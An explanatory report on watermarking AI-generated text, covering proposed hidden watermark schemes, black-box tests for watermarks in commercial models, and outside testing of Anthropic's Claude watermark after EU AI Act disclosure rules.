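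Switching off the watermark for single tokens hides fixed-sampling watermarks better. If each token has a 5% chance of being drawn at random in the ordinary way, 92% of 50-token answers contain at least one such token. Two answers from the same starting position usually diverge after the first changed word, so exact repeats become rare. At k = 2,048, the median p-value rose from 0.0004 with the watermark off for 1% of tokens to 0.03 with 2% and 0.65 with 5%. At k = 256, the test still detected the watermark with 5% of tokens switched off (p = 0.0007). Detection with the key should weaken only slightly, since 95% of the tokens still follow the secret sequence. More queries would restore some of the tester's power.

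### Water-Bag: pairing each key with its opposite

A small pool of keys does not hide a red-green watermark, because the keys' effects rarely cancel. Liu and colleagues designed Water-Bag to make them cancel. The provider pairs each key with an inverse and draws one key from the whole collection for each answer. If a word's natural probability is p and the key changes it to q, the inverse should change it to 2p − q, so that the average of the two is p.

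An exact inverse does not always exist. If the key raises the share of mangoes from 40% to 83%, the inverse would have to lower it to −3% for the two to average 40%. Swapping green and red comes close. The share of mangoes is 83% when it is the only green word and 8% when it is the only red one, which averages to 46%. A shift from 40% to 46% would be hard to find with the red-green test.

Liu and colleagues tried collections of different sizes on a red-green watermark. They also measured keyed detection after GPT-3.5 had rewritten the text, using the F1 score, which combines missed texts and false alarms (1 is perfect):

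| Keys, including inverses | Water-Probe, fixed phrase | Water-Probe, random phrase | F1 after rewriting | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.843 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.849 | 0.078 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.748 | 0.156 |
| 8 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.696 | 0.31 |

A single pair defeats the fixed-phrase test. The random-phrase test continues to work with more keys because the phrase partly reveals which key the provider drew, but with eight keys its z falls to 3.1, below the threshold. Keyed detection remained perfect on unedited text at every size, but it worsened on rewritten text as keys were added. The detector tries every key and keeps the highest score, so each extra key gives unmarked text another chance of a high score.

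### What a proof of undetectability requires

Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) set a much higher standard in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*. They call a watermark undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the watermarked model from the original, even when it can query both with any prompts and choose each prompt based on earlier answers. Testers of commercial models can't query the original, so they could miss a watermark that fails this standard.

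They prove that such watermarks exist, assuming only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The existence of these one-way functions is a standard assumption in cryptography. Their scheme treats text as a string of bits. Each answer starts without a watermark, and the software adds up −log₂ of each bit's probability, a measure of how surprising the bit is. When the total reaches a set level, λ, the text so far becomes a seed. From then on, the key, the seed and the position determine a number between 0 and 1 for each bit, and the software writes a 1 if that number is at most the model's probability of a 1.

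The watermark stays hidden as long as no seed repeats, because nobody without the key can then tell the numbers from fresh random ones. An opening with λ bits of surprise has a probability of at most 2^−λ, so after t − 1 answers the chance that the next one repeats an earlier seed is at most (t − 1) × 2^−λ. With λ = 40 and 10,000 earlier answers, that is about 1 in 100 million. To check a text, the key holder tries every possible opening as the seed and looks for an unusually strong match in the rest.

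A choice between four equally likely fruits contains only two bits of surprise. Tests for watermarks rely on such prompts because the same few answers keep recurring. Christ and colleagues prove that any watermark on low-entropy answers can be detected. At most 2^t answers have t bits of surprise or fewer, so a tester with access to the original model can estimate the probability of each one under the original and watermarked models and compare them. The number of queries grows exponentially with t, which makes this attack practical for short, predictable answers and impractical for long, varied ones. The scheme Christ and colleagues propose avoids the attack by leaving predictable answers unmarked.

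This restriction limits when detection with the key is guaranteed. For an answer of L bits, the proof guarantees it only if the answer contains at least (4/ln 2) × λ√L bits of surprise. With λ = 40 and 10,000 bits, or roughly 590 tokens at 17 bits each, this is about 23,000 bits, more than twice the surprise in 10,000 fair coin flips. The detector may do better in practice than the proof guarantees. In the basic version, changing one word in the opening destroys the seed and with it the watermark in the whole answer. A second version renews the seed as it goes, so a long enough untouched passage can still be recognised.

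Gloaguen and colleagues say the main practical obstacle is slow text generation, and note that the scheme has not been validated in experiments. Wang and Shang reviewed the field in December 2025 and still considered none of the provably undetectable schemes practical. One later scheme treats the model's choices as if they were bits with random errors, and another needs a vocabulary that grows with the key. Wang and Shang add their own construction, also theoretical, whose proof assumes that a noisy algebra problem is hard to solve. That proof does not cover the faster scheme they tested.

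Gloaguen and colleagues tried a compromise based on a watermark by Scott Aaronson. In the original, the key and the last few tokens give each candidate token a number r between 0 and 1, and the software picks the token with the largest r^(1/p), where p is the token's probability. The modified version does this only if the last few tokens were surprising enough, and otherwise samples normally. A string that the prompt dictates is unsurprising, so the watermark tends to be off in the text a tester examines. As they raised the surprise threshold, both the distinct-answer test and keyed detection weakened, but the distinct-answer test weakened faster. They did not measure how the change affects the watermark's resistance to editing, and they leave open whether any setting hides the watermark well enough while keeping it useful.

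## What the tests found on commercial models

### Null results in 2024

Gloaguen and colleagues ran their three tests on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. None of the nine p-values came close to 0.05:

| Test | GPT-4 | Claude 3 | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-green | 0.998 | 0.638 | 0.683 |
| Fixed-sampling | 0.938 | 0.844 | 0.938 |
| Cache-augmented | 0.51 | 0.135 | 0.478 |

The lowest p-value, 0.135, is unremarkable. If none of the models had a watermark, at least one of nine independent tests would give a p-value that low about 73% of the time.

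A null result means only that a test did not find the kind of watermark it looks for. The cache test assumed that the provider emptied a shared cache every 1,000 seconds, so it could have missed a watermark with a longer-lasting cache. The red-green test had also missed some watermarks on open models. A provider could also have used an entirely new design. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore drew no conclusion about whether the three models were watermarked. No provider had said that its model was watermarked, so the results could not be used to check the tests.

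Later in 2024, Google added SynthID-Text to the Gemini website and app. Gloaguen and colleagues ran the red-green test on Gemini 1.5 Flash through the API, the interface that developers' software uses, and again found no sign of a watermark. This fits Google's statement that it watermarked only the web and app versions. The researchers did not test those versions because that would have meant collecting thousands of answers by hand.

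### What providers now disclose

The duty to mark generated text under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks* explains that this duty is legally binding, while the accompanying Code of Practice is voluntary. About 190 organisations signed the Code, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to Nemecek and colleagues, the Code accepts watermarking as one technique among several, so a signature does not show that a company watermarks its text.

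On 14 August 2026, Anthropic said that new Claude models would carry a version of SynthID-Text and that older models would follow (*How Claude's text watermark works*). The watermark applies worldwide because the company had no lasting way to limit it to one region. By 3 December, the table in Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed text watermarks for 19 models, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. According to a footnote, six older models, including Haiku 4.5, may not reliably carry the watermark if the user changes temperature or similar sampling settings.

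Anthropic's detector is in private preview. Regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply to use it, as can some businesses that must check their own output.

OpenAI announced its text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October. It covers ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex for eligible users in the EU, and API customers anywhere can opt in, as Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*. OpenAI is giving researchers access to the detector first, according to its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*.

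Google also watermarks text, but *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) describes the public detector that Google released worldwide in October as a tool for images and videos.

### Ten attempts on Claude Fable 5.1

After Anthropic's announcement, outside testers had a commercial model to test that was supposed to have a watermark. From 6 to 13 September, Desyatirikov tested Claude Fable 5.1, then the only model in Anthropic's API released after the August cutoff. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, which Anthropic did not yet list as watermarked, served as controls.

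The first ten attempts used the red-green test with roughly 5 to 13 answers per cell, and none detected a watermark. Desyatirikov varied the set-up to rule out possible reasons for this. Runs of 6, 12 and 24 digits allowed for different context lengths. Nonsense words such as "zorp blen kwid tral" replaced the digits in case the watermark didn't apply to numbers. In two attempts, Claude first had to write a paragraph about bicycle gears, in case Anthropic marked only longer answers.

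One of those two attempts was uninformative because Claude chose pears in 612 of 628 answers. In the other nine, the test statistic S never exceeded 2, whereas it was 9 or 10 on Qwen2.5-3B with SynthID-Text at similar sample sizes. Claude's choices were also not too predictable, since the cells Desyatirikov measured averaged 0.6 to 0.95 bits of uncertainty.

### Contexts copied from the prompt

One possible reason for these null results is repeated-context masking, the rule that SynthID-Text does not mark the same context twice. In the public code, the list of used contexts does not include those in the prompt. A provider could add them, a variant that Desyatirikov calls prompt-aware. This would be sensible because the software would then not mark passages that the model copies from the user.

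With prompt-aware masking, the software has already stored a context such as 3333 when the model copies it from the standard test prompt, so the software leaves the fruit unmarked. When Desyatirikov made this change to Qwen2.5-3B, S fell from 9 to 1, the same as without a watermark. The watermark was still active elsewhere in the answer, but collecting more answers would not have helped because none carried it at the word the test measures.

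The experiment shows how a working watermark can escape the test. It does not show that Anthropic's software handles prompts this way.

### Two redesigned prompts

To avoid this kind of masking, the context must appear for the first time in the model's own answer. Desyatirikov first described the number instead of writing it out, but that wording caused the false alarm on the unmarked Qwen2.5-3B.

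The second redesign used masking as a signal. The model had to write two lines, each with a run of digits and a fruit. In half the requests, both lines used the same digits, so the software should leave the second fruit unmarked. In the other half, the digits differed, so the software should mark the second fruit. If the model's choice of second fruit differed between the two halves, that would suggest a watermark.

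The test detected the watermark in Qwen2.5-3B with either kind of masking (p = 0.011) and found none in the unmarked model (p = 0.30). On Claude, however, it gave p = 0.001 for both Fable and the unmarked Haiku 4.5.

The wording of the request had changed how Claude planned its answer. Fable chose bananas on the first line in 42% of answers when asked for repeated digits and in 13% when asked for different ones. Masking could not explain this difference, because no context had yet occurred twice. Neither Claude model ever used the same fruit on both lines, so a difference on the first line also affected the second. Tests on Qwen2.5-3B had not revealed the problem. It was found only because Desyatirikov also tested an unmarked Claude model.

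### A forty-digit number

The final prompt shows a forty-digit number with a space after every digit and asks the model to write it without spaces before choosing a fruit, so the compact number appears first in the answer. The nine contexts differ only in the last digit, so no digit stands out in the request as one did in the first redesign. Claude appears to group digits three to a token, which would make the number and the spaces around it 16 tokens long, enough to cover a long watermark context.

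Desyatirikov also changed how the test computes its p-value. The original version shuffles all the cells in the grid, but Claude's choice of fruit depends strongly on the verb. The new version shuffles cells only within each row (within-prefix permutation), which preserves the differences between verbs. It tests whether the same final digits shift the choice in the same direction for many verbs.

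Before collecting the main data, Desyatirikov set the conditions for declaring a detection. The p-value had to be below 0.01 on Fable and above 0.05 on Haiku 4.5, the answers had to be varied enough, and refusals could not cluster on particular digits.

Fable gave S = 4 and p = 0.0005, while both controls gave S = 1 and p = 1.00. Fable's p-value depends on how the test estimates noise. Desyatirikov had decided in advance to use the released code's method. With the method described in the paper, S on Fable is still 4, but p rises to 0.055.

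A second measure does not use the threshold for flagging cells. For each final digit, it takes the share of answers naming the model's favourite fruit, relative to each verb's usual level, and averages it over the verbs. The gap between the digits with the highest and lowest averages was 57 percentage points on Fable, 7 on Haiku 4.5 and 12 on Sonnet 5. Fable chose kiwis about 70% of the time when the number ended in 1 or 2, but about 20% of the time when it ended in 3, 5 or 6.

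The planned verdict was nevertheless inconclusive. Anthropic's safety filter refused 44% of the requests to Fable, labelling them "cyber". In the first round, refusals ranged from 78 for one final digit to 177 for another, which broke the last condition. A filter that more often removes answers naming kiwis after some digits than after others can create a pattern even without a watermark.

Two later checks make this less likely. Cells with more refusals did not tend to have higher or lower shares of the favourite fruit (r = −0.03). Among the 73 cells where the filter refused fewer than 30% of requests, the gap was still 0.55.

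Desyatirikov then changed the prompt in two ways. When the prompt showed the same number without spaces, so that Claude could copy it, the filter refused no requests and the gap fell to 0.10. Prompt-aware masking would produce this result. When Desyatirikov replaced the first 39 digits, the gap was 0.51, but different final digits now favoured kiwis, as should happen with a watermark. However, the filter refused 37% of these requests, and the planned test did not detect a watermark in this second grid.

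### The November re-check

By 8 November, Anthropic's table listed Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 as watermarked. Desyatirikov sent the September prompts to both models again, and also to two newer models that had carried the watermark since launch. The filter blocked none of these requests.

| Model | Gap, September | Gap, November | S and p, November | Correlation with Fable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 4, p = 0.016 | +0.86 |
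| Haiku 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0, p = 1.00 | +0.52 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | not tested | 0.48 | 5, p = 0.0005 | +0.78 |
| Haiku 5.5 | not tested | 0.39 | 0, p = 1.00 | +0.89 |

Sonnet 5 had changed substantially, and its new preferences resembled those of Fable in September. The next table shows how far each final digit moved the share of kiwis, in percentage points:

| Final digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
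|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, September | +23 | +27 | −27 | −7 | −30 | −22 | +16 | +9 | +10 |
| Sonnet 5, November | +20 | +8 | −24 | −21 | −27 | −5 | +21 | +16 | +12 |

Such a match is expected if the models share a watermark key and split the number into the same tokens. Anthropic's token counter gave matching counts for all five models.

Sonnet 5's result was still inconclusive under the rules set before the re-check, because its p-value fell between 0.01 and 0.05. Sonnet 5.5 met the conditions for a detection, although Desyatirikov had classed that test as exploratory. Haiku 5.5 chose kiwis 76% of the time, so few cells could cross the threshold, but its gap was clear.

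Haiku 4.5 showed no clear shift. It copied the number correctly in only 46% of its answers, and a wrong digit can change the context. But even if the incorrect copies contributed nothing, a shift like Sonnet 5's should have left a gap of about 0.2 in the share of kiwis, and the gap was 0.07. Sampling settings, which Anthropic warns about, don't obviously explain the small gap either, since Desyatirikov reports using the defaults. Haiku 4.5 may have a weaker watermark, or one that works differently.

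### Watermark, digit preference or filter

The September results alone could not distinguish a watermark from a natural preference for certain fruits after certain digits. Desyatirikov ran the forty-digit prompt on an unwatermarked Qwen3-8B, a larger open model, and found a gap of 0.59, slightly more than Fable's. In five simulated tests with 50 answers per cell, the new p-value wrongly indicated a watermark every time, with S between 3 and 6. Adding SynthID-Text raised the gap to 0.86 and S to between 7 and 9. On both measures, Fable looked more like Qwen3-8B without the watermark than with it.

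The drop to 0.10 when Fable could copy the number does not show whether it carries a watermark either, because the unmarked Qwen3-8B also dropped to 0.10 with that prompt. The small gaps on Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 in September were evidence against a natural preference, but Fable might have differed from those related models.

Sonnet 5 provides much better evidence because it was tested before and after Anthropic listed it as marked. A fixed preference cannot explain why the gap grew from 0.12 to 0.47 on identical prompts. Sonnet 5's September results already correlated with Fable's at +0.53, perhaps by chance or because the models share a slight preference, but a preference that weak could not produce the November gap.

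Anthropic's table does not show when the company switched the watermark on or whether it changed anything else about Sonnet 5. Another update could have altered the model's preferences, but it would also have had to make them resemble Fable's.

The refusal filter is now the weakest explanation, because Sonnet 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 all showed the pattern without any refusals. The filter may still have distorted the size of the shift on Fable.

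Desyatirikov concludes that a watermark with shared keys is the most plausible explanation, and the re-check supports this. If so, Anthropic does not use a fresh key for every answer. The match between Fable in September and Sonnet 5 in November also suggests that the same key, or the same small pool of keys, stayed in use for two months. The null result on Haiku 4.5 remains unexplained, so a null result from this prompt does not prove that a model is unmarked.

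### What outsiders can verify

In September 2026, Nemecek and colleagues expressed doubts about outside verification because evidence about a published method differs from evidence about a company's own version of it. They tested the open-source SynthID-Text on two open models and found no measurable effect on the quality of prose. The watermark lowered the share of correct computer programs by 3.1 percentage points on one model and had no measurable effect on the other. These results provide little evidence about Claude, because Anthropic has not disclosed how strong its watermark is or whether it switches the watermark off when the model has few plausible words to choose from.

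Such a cutoff could also make a presence test fail, because the test depends on short answers with only a few options. Desyatirikov had to guess all the undisclosed settings, which also include the context length, the number of keys and the treatment of text copied from the prompt.

The November re-check shows that outsiders can learn more than this argument suggests, because they can find a pattern that appears when a provider says it has started marking a model. But the main September and November grids took more than 30,000 answers, and the most persuasive comparison relied on Anthropic's own table of which models were marked and when.

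The forty-digit prompt might also help test whether a provider gives each customer a separate key, which would let it trace a text to an account. Nemecek and colleagues leave that question to auditors. If two customers' answers shifted after the same digits, the customers would probably share a key, while different patterns would suggest separate keys. Nobody has reported trying this. Even if the patterns matched, the provider could still give other customers their own keys, so only an audit of its key management could rule out tracing altogether.

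Nemecek and colleagues call for providers to help close the remaining gaps by disclosing their settings and releasing matching sets of answers with and without the watermark. They also want detectors that report a score instead of a yes or no, independent audits, a common testing procedure and detection that works across companies. Desyatirikov has asked Anthropic for access to its detector, which could show whether Fable's answers carry the watermark, but not whether the watermark caused the shift in fruit.

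OpenAI's opt-in for API customers may provide some of the missing evidence. If a customer can request both watermarked and unwatermarked answers from the same model, a tester can compare them directly instead of inferring which words the model would favor without the watermark.
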